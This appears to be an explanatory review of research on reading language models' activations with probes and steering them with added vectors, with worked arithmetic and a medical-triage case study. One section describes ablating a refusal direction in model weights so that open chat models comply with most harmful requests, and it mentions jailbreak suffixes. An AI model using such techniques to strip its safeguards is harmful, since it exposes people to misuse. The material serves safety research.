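# When Reading a Model's Internal Knowledge Does Not Give the Power to Correct It

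## What does it mean to read a model's internal state, and to steer it?

A large language model turns text into an answer by computing many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record or change these numbers while the model runs. Researchers can use the recordings to estimate whether a statement is false, an answer is wrong or a patient is in danger. Steering means changing the activations to change the answer. Much research rests on the hope that anyone who can detect an error inside a model can also correct it there.

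A model's answer sometimes fails to reflect information that can be read from its activations. Suppose a patient writes that her lips have swollen since she took a new antibiotic. The model tells her to mention it at her next appointment, while a simple classifier working on the activations from the same run flags an emergency. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mismatch in *Interpretability without actionability*. By their keyword count, Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, missed 79 of 144 medical hazards, but a classifier on its activations told hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly.

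### Reading

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In Qwen 2.5 7B the list has 3,584 entries, and 28 layers work on it in turn. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, in two steps that Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write roughly as

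$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x')).$$

Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and Norm rescales the vector first. The running sum is called the residual stream. In the patient's message, attention can carry information from "swollen" to the later vector at "antibiotic". By a middle layer, this vector may therefore reflect a possible allergic reaction rather than just a medicine. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Information in a middle layer can therefore affect the answer only if later layers or this final conversion use it.

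The usual reading instrument is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If $h$ had only two entries, (1, 1), and the weights were (3, 4) with $b = 0$, the score would be 7. To build a probe for medical hazards, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled cases, saves the activations at one layer, and fits the weights so that hazardous cases score high and harmless ones low. The researcher then tests the probe on cases that weren't used for fitting. The probe is separate from the model, and none of the model's layers use $w$ in their computations.

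Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three hazardous cases score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The hazardous case scores higher in five of the six possible hazardous-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases. The share of hazardous cases it catches and the number of false alarms it raises depend on where someone sets the threshold. The best probe of Basu and colleagues reached 0.982, which therefore does not mean that it catches 98 per cent of emergencies.

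A probe needs a concept chosen in advance and labels for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and then to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = f W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

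ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat h$ and penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. Basu and colleagues expanded Qwen's vector of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features in this way. People then name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. A feature that responds to "ambulance", "siren" and "paramedic" would probably be called "emergency services". One can also use an SAE to intervene by setting a feature to a chosen value and passing the rebuilt vector to the next layer.

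### Pushing

Most steering is simpler than that. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the general recipe: pick a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. In symbols,

$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} + \text{strength} \times \text{direction}.$$

A common choice of direction is the mean difference, which is the model's average activation on examples with the concept minus its average activation on examples without it. If prompts about love average (3, 1) and prompts about hate average (1, 1), the mean difference is (2, 0). Adding it at strength 0.5 turns an activation of (1.5, 4) into (2.5, 4), which ideally makes the text that follows warmer. A related method, directional ablation, instead removes the activation's component along the direction, which would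 turn (1.5, 4) into (0, 4).

The weights of a probe can serve as the direction too, and then the probe can also set the size of the push. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the smallest push that moves the probe's score to a target:

$$u = \frac{\text{target} - \text{score}}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With the weights (3, 4) and the score of 7 from before, reaching a score of 12 takes a push of 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). The activation becomes (1.6, 1.8), and the probe now gives exactly 12 because the push was calculated to produce that score. A changed probe score at the layer of the push is therefore no evidence that the model's answer will change.

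### Three separate questions

*Monitorability* is how reliably an observer can read a model's internal states. (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) instead applies the word to the reasoning that a model writes out.) *Steerability* is how reliably an intervention on these internal states changes behaviour in the intended way. *Correction* is turning wrong behaviour into right behaviour without spoiling behaviour that was already right.

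Experiments that test both reading and steering show that a probe can read a model's internal state accurately even when pushing along the probe's direction does not reliably steer the model. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of public models with snapshots saved during training, at eight snapshots each. At every size, probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first snapshot on. Xun then pushed along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the effect was not distinguishable from the random ones. In four of the other five, the push moved the answer the wrong way, and in one it moved the answer the right way.

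This result clearly shows that high readability does not guarantee that a push will have an effect, though it is perhaps less striking than it looks from the numbers. The first snapshot comes after only 1,000 training steps, when the three largest models' answer scores were close to chance. A near-perfect probe at that stage may well have picked up some surface property of the prompts that the model did not use. Xun also tested only one kind of push, at a single layer.

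A vector can also steer a model without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used the logit lens to read function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an internal vector. Some function vectors steered with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet the logit lens produced only incoherent tokens from them. The reverse pattern, readable but useless for steering, appeared in only 3 of 72 instances. Part of this result is due to the limits of the logit lens, since a small nonlinear probe could decode five of ten vectors that the lens had missed. The other five still steered the model, although every decoder tried failed to read them.

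*Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone. That seems right for testing whether a represented variable matters to behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether steering can correct the model's errors. Suppose a model reads 100 patient messages, 40 of them emergencies. It catches 20 of the emergencies and correctly reassures all 60 of the other patients. Steering it to answer "call an ambulance" every time is very effective at changing its behaviour, but this repairs 20 errors and creates 60, so the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 40. Any report of corrected errors therefore also needs to state how many correct answers became wrong.

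Steering can also cause damage that goes unmeasured. Ostermann and colleagues judge methods of adapting models partly by specificity, meaning that a change improves the chosen ability with little effect on others. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured these side effects in a setting where the right values are known exactly. A small transformer was trained on text from two independent random processes, each with a hidden condition whose optimal estimate can be calculated from the visible symbols. Erramilli steered the model's estimate of the first condition with a direction that deliberately included some of the second. Error on the target fell from 25.02 to 4.81, which would look like good control if nothing else were measured. But movement in the other estimate, which should have stayed still, rose from 0.037 to 0.079.

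### Where the expectation came from

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2017 to find out what information each layer of a network holds. In the same year, Alec Radford and colleagues described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable. Fixing the unit's value made the model write favourable or unfavourable text, so the same number could be used both to read sentiment and to steer it.

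In late 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a direction in a model's activations separating true statements from false ones can be found without labels, by looking for a score that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. Their result suggested that activations could contain the correct answer to a question even when the model's output was wrong. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which looks for directions that represent high-level concepts such as honesty and uses them to read a model and to change it. Other groups reported that year that adding vectors to the activations during a run could shift the sentiment of a model's output or make its answers more truthful.

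Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. This suggests that if honesty is a direction, measuring along it reads honesty and moving along it produces honesty. Xun calls it an "implicit syllogism" to infer that a concept's representation is a useful lever because the concept is readable. Early successes support that conclusion for the concepts tested, but they don't make the inference valid. Engineers in an older field have long had a standard counterexample to inferences of this form.

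### Observability and controllability

Control theory is the mathematics of regulating machines and processes. Around 1960, Rudolf Kálmán distinguished two properties of a system. It is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state, and controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. A system can have one property without the other.

Let the first state become 0.9 times itself plus whatever input the operator chooses, and let the second become 0.8 times itself. The only instrument shows their sum:

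$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1 + u, \qquad x_2 \to 0.8\,x_2, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2.$$

Suppose the input is zero and the instrument shows 15, then 12.5. If both states had shrunk by the factor 0.8, the second reading would have been 12. The extra 0.5 comes from the first state, which shrinks by the factor 0.9 instead. That 0.5 is a tenth of the first state, so the first state was 5 and the second was 10. In principle, the same calculation recovers both states from any pair of readings, after subtracting the known input. However, an error of 0.1 in the second reading shifts the estimate of the first state by 1.

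The operator cannot change the second state, even knowing its value exactly, because neither the input nor the first state appears in its equation. It will be 8 after one step, then 6.4, then 5.12, whatever the operator does. If the instrument showed only the second state, the operator could easily move the first but would see no trace of it in the readings. Textbooks call observability and controllability "dual", meaning that a system is observable exactly when a different system, obtained by transposing its matrices, is controllable. This does not mean that either property implies the other in the same system.

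Several groups have applied these ideas to neural networks. In Erramilli's terms, the transformer is the plant (the thing being controlled), the probe is the observer, the rule that converts the estimated error into a push size is the controller, and the direction of the push is the actuator. Across ten observers of varying quality, with the other parts held fixed, control error rose with observer error (rank correlation 0.95). A more accurate reading therefore improves control, provided the actuator works. Nguyen and colleagues treat successive layers as successive moments in time and the mean difference as the error to remove. On that view, ordinary steering is a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error and never fully removes that error under a lasting disturbance.

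Buurmeijer and colleagues call a feature observable at a layer if one fixed map recovers its value from the activations for every input, and controllable if one fixed way of editing the activations brings the behaviour into a target range for every input. They call the two properties independent. Working for every input is a strict requirement. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between outputs that are reachable from one starting prompt and outputs that are reachable from all of them. In its tests, which mostly used prompts as the means of control, controllability was fragile and varied with the model and task. Steering that works on a handful of prompts shows only the weaker property, that the output is reachable from those prompts.

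The analogy is limited because the operator in the two-state example has only one input, connected to one state. A researcher with a model's weights can set any coordinate of the activations, at any layer, to any value, including zero. Classical formal tests fit other designs better, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) applies them mainly to state-space models such as Mamba, whose update rule resembles the equations above.

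Under their strict definitions, observability and controllability apply the opposite way round. If the system's output is the model's answer, an internal quantity that never influences the answer is *unobservable*, because nobody could infer it from the answers, but perfectly controllable, because anyone with write access can set it. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses the terms this way and measures a neuron's observability by how strongly it affects the output. A probe avoids the problem by reading the internal state directly, but a push must still travel through the remaining layers to reach the answer.

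Steering the robot model π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, had the intended effect in one experiment but not in another. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe at each of 18 layers for progress, the share of a task that remains to be done. At the first layer, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction by an amount that stood for a fifth of the task. The readings at all later layers stayed the same, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from further along in the task. Buurmeijer and colleagues used the same kind of additive push on other features of π0.5. This kept the robot's behaviour closer to set limits while it still carried out its tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm. Both teams had the same write access, but they pushed on different features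 and the details of the push also differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

*Stories in Space* (2026) pushed a language model's internal state along a probe's weights and tracked the effect from layer to layer. A push at one layer was detectable there, but it disappeared within a few layers and left behaviour unchanged. When the same kind of push was applied to a range of layers, its effect lasted to the output.

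## Where has a readout become a working control?

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, one of the first methods to turn probes into a working control. They designed it to make models from Meta's LLaMA family answer more truthfully, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Probes on LLaMA 7B's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model itself gave true answers. The method tries to close that gap by changing the model's activations at many layers at once.

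1. Each attention step in LLaMA 7B consists of 32 heads, which work side by side and each produce a vector before the model merges them into the residual stream. Over 32 layers this makes 1,024 heads. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each one, to tell true answers from false. The best probe reached 83 per cent accuracy on held-out examples.
2. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and left the rest alone.
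3. For each chosen head they took the mean difference between true and false answers, scaled it to length 1 (call it $\theta$), and measured the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's activations along it.
4. At every token of a new answer, they added a push to the head's output:

$$\text{new output} = \text{old output} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 15, so each chosen head's activation shifted by 15 standard deviations. The main score requires answers to be informative as well as truthful, because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent. The score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

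These are large gains for a method that needs a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining. But the probes only determined where to intervene. The mean difference gave a better direction for the intervention than the probes' weights, and Li and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads by trying several values. A good prompt also did better than the intervention alone. Showing LLaMA 7B a few sample questions with truthful answers brought it to 49.5 per cent, and adding the intervention brought it to 51.4.

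### The refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues found a much stronger control in 2024. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they asked whether one direction in the residual stream carries that behaviour. They ran 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. To get candidate directions for each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets at every layer and at each of the last few tokens of the prompt.

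To pick one, they tried every candidate on further prompts. Removing the direction had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones. Removing it also had to leave the answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. With the winner $r$, scaled to length 1, they could then steer both ways. To suppress refusal, they applied directional ablation at every layer and every token:

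$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r.$$

Adding the original mean difference at a single layer caused refusal. After this addition, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three benefits of yoga by warning that yoga can be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing them so that no layer can write along $r$. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited in this way on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of misuse. Qwen 14B complied with 84.3 per cent and Llama 2 7B with 79.9 per cent. Most scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. Restoring Llama 2's standard system prompt, a block of safety instructions placed before the conversation, cut its compliance to 22.6 per cent, which complicates the picture of refusal as a single switch. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models.

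The direction also serves as a readout. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produce activations that lie far along it and harmless ones do not. Adding a jailbreak suffix (a string of odd text that gets the model to comply) moves the activations for harmful requests back towards those for harmless ones. This is about the best case for the view that reading gives control, since the same direction tracks refusal and can be used to remove or induce it. But Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effects on behaviour. Their success shows that one direction can have both properties, but not that someone looking only for the best readout would have found it.

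### Hundreds of concepts at once

Refusal might be a special case, because developers train it into chat models. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a much broader test, published in *Science* that February, in which Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for 512 concepts in large open models. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists fears (of marriage, of buttons), moods, experts, favourite places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace among them.

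For each concept, the team trained a classifier on the activations from about a hundred prompts with the concept and a hundred without it. The classifier, a recursive feature machine, can learn curved boundaries as well as straight ones, so it has no single list of weights to use as a direction. The team instead asked which direction of change in the activations moves the classifier's prediction most. If $f$ is the classifier and $\nabla f(h_i)$ the gradient of its prediction at example $i$, they computed

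$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

and took the top eigenvector of $M$, which is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average. Adding this vector at the model's layers steers it. The whole procedure took under a minute per concept on one graphics processor.

The same method worked well for monitoring. On HaluEval, which tests whether an answer contains made-up content, classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were right 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4o reading the same texts. The gap was much smaller on FAVA, another hallucination test, where the classifiers scored 68.4 per cent and GPT-4o scored 66.9 per cent.

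Steering a model towards "conspiracy theorist" made it explain a famous photograph of the Earth as a cover-up, and steering against refusal produced instructions for using cocaine. UC San Diego also reports that steering improved translation of code from Python to C++. The team observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", but could not test closed models such as Claude.

So one method can both read and steer, but much of the evidence for the two abilities concerns different concepts. The monitoring tests covered hallucination, toxicity and harmful requests, while the 512 steered concepts are mostly matters of tone, stance and character. Beaglehole and colleagues did steer hallucination, but they showed steering that increases it. When asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes, the steered Llama invented a calculation of how many do. Making a model hallucinate more is presumably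 much easier than making it hallucinate less, since any wrong answer will do. They call it an open question why directions that detect a concept should also steer it.

The count of 512 also needs a success rate. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the original choices and the original way of judging success, and only 49.3 per cent of the concepts were steerable. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn, and they then changed which of these tokens they took activations from, a seemingly minor detail. Taking activations two tokens earlier, with the same prompts and the same kind of classifier, raised the share of steerable fears from 10.3 to 74.5 per cent but lowered the share of steerable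 moods from 99.0 to 72.5 per cent.

Davarmanesh and colleagues evoked each concept with a phrase at the start of the prompt, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". At each layer, they chose the token with the highest attention to that phrase, which alone raised overall success to 78.2 per cent. They then trained the classifier to predict the token's level of attention to the phrase instead of a yes-or-no label, and steered only at layers where that attention was significantly high. This raised success to about 95 per cent.

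This affects how to interpret every negative result about steering. If a researcher had tested fears with only the original token, a failure rate of about 90 per cent would have looked like strong evidence that models represent fears without using them, when in fact the vectors were poor. A null result like Xun's, from one kind of push at one layer, is therefore better evidence that the push was ineffective than that the model doesn't use the concept.

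### Confidence and the decision to answer

Tone and character are easy to change without making an answer better or worse. Confidence is closer to the problem of correction, because a model that could act on low confidence would make fewer errors. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do this. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult trivia questions with four options each and recorded the probability it put on its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. This confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

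GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. Confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would skip, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of roughly 77 per cent.

That is a correlation, so Kumaran and colleagues then steered an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's confidence in the best answer far exceeded its confidence in abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in correctness. They used the mean difference in activations between the groups as the steering vector, scaled it to 3 per cent of the typical size of the residual stream, and multiplied it by up to 2. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained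 on 66.5 per cent of 500 new questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

This steering is very effective at changing when Gemma answers, but it does little to improve which answers it gives. The reported accuracies allow a rough count. Out of every 100 questions, Gemma answers 33.5 under low-confidence steering and gets 59.2 per cent of them right, which makes about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Under high-confidence steering it answers 93 and gets 53.7 per cent right, or about 50 right and 43 wrong. That is about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. The steering might still be well worth having for a medical assistant that ought to abstain more.

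Kumaran and colleagues also estimated that 67.1 per cent of the push's effect came from a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2 per cent from a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. The first figure is somewhat suspect because "confidence in abstaining" is the probability that the model will choose to abstain, which is very nearly the outcome the analysis is meant to explain. The vector also comes from a contrast that includes this probability, so it may partly represent answering itself rather than confidence. The experiment shows convincingly that something in these activations controls abstention, but it is less certain that this is a general sense of confidence.

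### How steering compares with simply asking

These successes don't establish whether steering is better than a well-written prompt. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares the two directly and also scores reading and steering on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues drew sets of 500 concepts from machine-written descriptions of SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, they had a language model write training texts that contained the concept and others that didn't.

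The detection task asks each method to tell new texts with the concept from texts without it, and the score is the AUROC. In the steering task the model must follow an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a recipe, while bringing in the concept. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}},$$

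which is zero if any part is zero. A fluent recipe (2) that follows the instruction (2) and forces in the concept awkwardly (1) gets 1.5. A perfect recipe without the concept gets nothing, and so does a stream of babble about the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not scored | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
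| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

These are averages over both models and two layers in each. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the concept is present. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction to make the model write about the concept and uses the same direction to detect it.

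The bottom row is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that reading gives control. On the same concepts and in the same models, linear probes were among the best methods for reading and the worst for steering. The mean difference was equally good for reading and more than twice as good for steering, though still poor. Detection scores therefore could not have shown which of the three best reading methods to use for steering.

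SAEs did badly on both tasks, but a later result revises that part of the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features were better than their machine-written labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. After filtering for features that visibly affect the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per site. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several sites, though prompting still did better.

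The comparison with LoRA is somewhat favorable to the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into a text than a machine-written description. LoRA might well have scored higher on them too. They also picked the features that matched best, whereas AxBench starts from a concept and requires finding a vector for it. They do establish that a bad label can make a good feature look useless. Still, they call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products.

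Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to hold every such method to this standard, counting a steering method as a success only if it beats prompting and fine-tuning. That seems right for tasks like adding a topic to a recipe, which a model will do when prompted. It fits less well where training has taught the model not to comply. Asking a chat model to stop refusing usually fails, but removing one direction from its activations usually works. AxBench has no tasks of this kind, so it probably understates what steering can add.

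### What the successes share

In most of these cases, the model can already produce either behaviour, and the intervention changes which one appears. A chat model refuses some requests and complies with others, and Gemma answers some questions and skips others. The 512 concepts fit this pattern almost by construction, because each vector comes from prompts that tell the model to act out the concept. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, and vectors for output format also fit.

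Truthfulness fits less neatly because the right answer differs from question to question, so no single push can contain them all. But a push can favour whichever answer the model associates with accurate text over the one it associates with popular belief. LLaMA improved even more when the prompt included a few sample answers, which suggests that many of the right answers were already available to the model.

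Bau Lab's teaching page describes experiments on computer code that come closer to a real exception. A code model predicts the type of a variable, for instance whether it holds a number or a piece of text. Edits that leave the program's meaning unchanged, such as renaming variables, can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Adding a vector at the last token repaired many of these errors, about as well as fine-tuning did. Vectors computed from Python programs also worked on TypeScript, another language. This is full correction rather than a choice between two behaviours, since the right type depends on the program. But the experiment included only programs whose types the model had predicted correctly before the edit, so the vector restored an ability the model had already shown. Better translation from Python to C++ could be a stronger exception if the unsteered model could not have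 produced those translations under any prompt, but nobody seems to have checked.

Steering a model with a vector may fail even when the model is capable of the behaviour. On AxBench, Gemma can write about the concepts when prompted, but steering with the probe's direction fails to make it do so. Llama can play someone who is afraid of marriage, but whether a vector produces this behaviour depends on which formatting token the researcher took it from.

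The successes also relied on a good deal of trial and error. Li and colleagues tuned the strength, Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate direction, and Davarmanesh and colleagues arrived at their method after seeing which tokens failed. In these cases, reading narrowed the search, but the researchers needed behavioural tests to complete it. The best evidence that reading can provide most of what is needed for control comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who removed the filter for effects on the output and chose features only by how well they predicted the tags. Steering got only modestly worse. They still had to find the right strength for each feature by steering the model with it and grading the outputs.

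## How often does steering fix errors when the right answer can be read inside the model?

The triage study by Basu and colleagues gives one of the fullest counts of the errors steering fixes and the right answers it breaks. The study uses 400 patient messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 describe a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these describe a hazard. Three physicians labelled every message.

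The models had to assess each message for a care coordinator and recommend an action. A program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 per cent) and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless messages.

Basu and colleagues subtract this 45.1 per cent from the best probe's AUROC of 98.2 per cent and call the result a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour. An AUROC is not a share of hazards caught, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96 per cent of the messages correctly, and the model answered 70 per cent correctly.

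Part of this smaller gap comes from the keyword list. Qwen often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", a natural phrase when addressing a coordinator, but the list did not include it. A refined list raised the share of hazards caught to 72.9 per cent. The probe's score may also be inflated, because most hazards came from the physician and most harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier that recognised only the source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so it is unclear how much of the probe's accuracy reflects medical knowledge.

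### Four attempts to fix the missed hazards

The first attempt used a different model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Users can set each concept to any value from 0 to 1. For each message, Basu and colleagues changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. For the second attempt, they trained an SAE on Qwen's activations and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught.

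The third and fourth attempts use nearly the same method. Both add the mean difference in activations between caught and missed hazards to the activation at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The two differ mainly in how Basu and colleagues chose the layer. They chose layer 22 because the logit lens showed that words like "ambulance" ranked most differently there between caught and missed hazards, and layer 23 because it had the best probe.

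| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Mean difference, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Mean difference, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
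| Mean difference, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 fixed, 7 broken |
| Mean difference, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The Steerling counts cover only the messages that the physician wrote. With the concepts set to fixed levels, the best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, which is odd for a method meant to make the model notice hazards. Switching off random concepts corrected even more errors. With random concepts off, Steerling caught 31 per cent of the hazards it had originally missed and 38 per cent of those it had originally caught. These rates are so close that its original detections look largely like chance. If so, almost any disturbance would change which hazards it catches, and we can learn little from the experiment about correcting a model with a stable ability.

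The SAE result is also hard to interpret because Basu and colleagues trained 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, far too many for the features to be easy to interpret. Steering had exactly zero effect, even with random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a fault in the set-up could also explain this, because passing activations through an SAE's imperfect reconstruction usually changes at least a few answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which also found no reliable gain from steering on medical questions, ruled out such a fault in its own set-up by steering refusal with the same code.

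Steering along the mean difference worked better at higher strengths. At strength 1, it was no better than steering in a random direction. Basu and colleagues seem to have generated the steered answers by always taking the most likely token, but the baseline answers with some random sampling. This may explain why weak steering fixed five to seven answers and broke five to seven, whichever direction was used. At strength 5 and layer 23, the mean difference gave a net gain of 10 correct detections, while the random direction fixed 3 and broke 9. At strength 10, the net gain was 15, but they ran out of compute before testing a random direction at that strength.

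So the mean-difference vector had an effect that a random push lacked, and the gains were still growing when the tests stopped. These results only weakly support the claim of "fundamental limitations" in Basu and colleagues' summary. However, they built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might well do worse on new messages.

The study also didn't test steering along the direction that separates hazards from harmless messages, which is the one the accurate probe reads. It used a vector that separates caught hazards from missed ones, with an AUROC of only 0.814. That vector is 60 degrees from the hazard direction (cosine similarity 0.50). The study therefore shows that an accurate readout and a weak correction can occur in the same model, but it doesn't show that steering along the direction the accurate probe reads would correct errors only weakly.

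Basu and colleagues do not report how steering affected responses to the harmless messages. This is a serious gap because the vector contrasts answers that urge action with answers that don't, so adding it may make urgent advice more common for all patients. Without steering, Qwen correctly reassured 216 patients. The strongest steering caught 15 more hazards, but if it also caused false alarms for 15 of those 216 patients (7 per cent), the total number of correct answers would not rise. A clinic would probably accept far more than 15 false alarms to catch 15 more hazards, but it would need to know how many false alarms to expect.

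### The break-even point

Suppose that a share $e$ of a model's answers are wrong. Steering fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b$ of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

$$e f - (1-e)\, b,$$

which is positive only if

$$e > \frac{b}{f+b}.$$

In Basu and colleagues' best result, steering fixed 19 of 79 errors ($f$ = 24 per cent) and broke 4 of 65 correct answers ($b$ = 6 per cent). The break-even error rate is therefore about 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, steering would fix about 48 and break about 49.

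Qwen missed 55 per cent of the hazards by the original keyword count, which is far above this point. By the refined count, it missed only 39 of the 144. At the same rates, steering would then fix about 9 and break about 6, a net gain of 3 instead of 15. A method that looks useful on a weak model can easily make a strong one worse. At these rates, a model with 50 errors in 1,000 answers would gain 12 right answers and lose 58, though the rates would not stay exactly the same, and a better model's right answers may be harder to break.

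The estimate of 20 per cent is also very uncertain, because it depends on only 23 changed answers. Combining the ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates gives a range of about 7 to 48 per cent for the break-even point.

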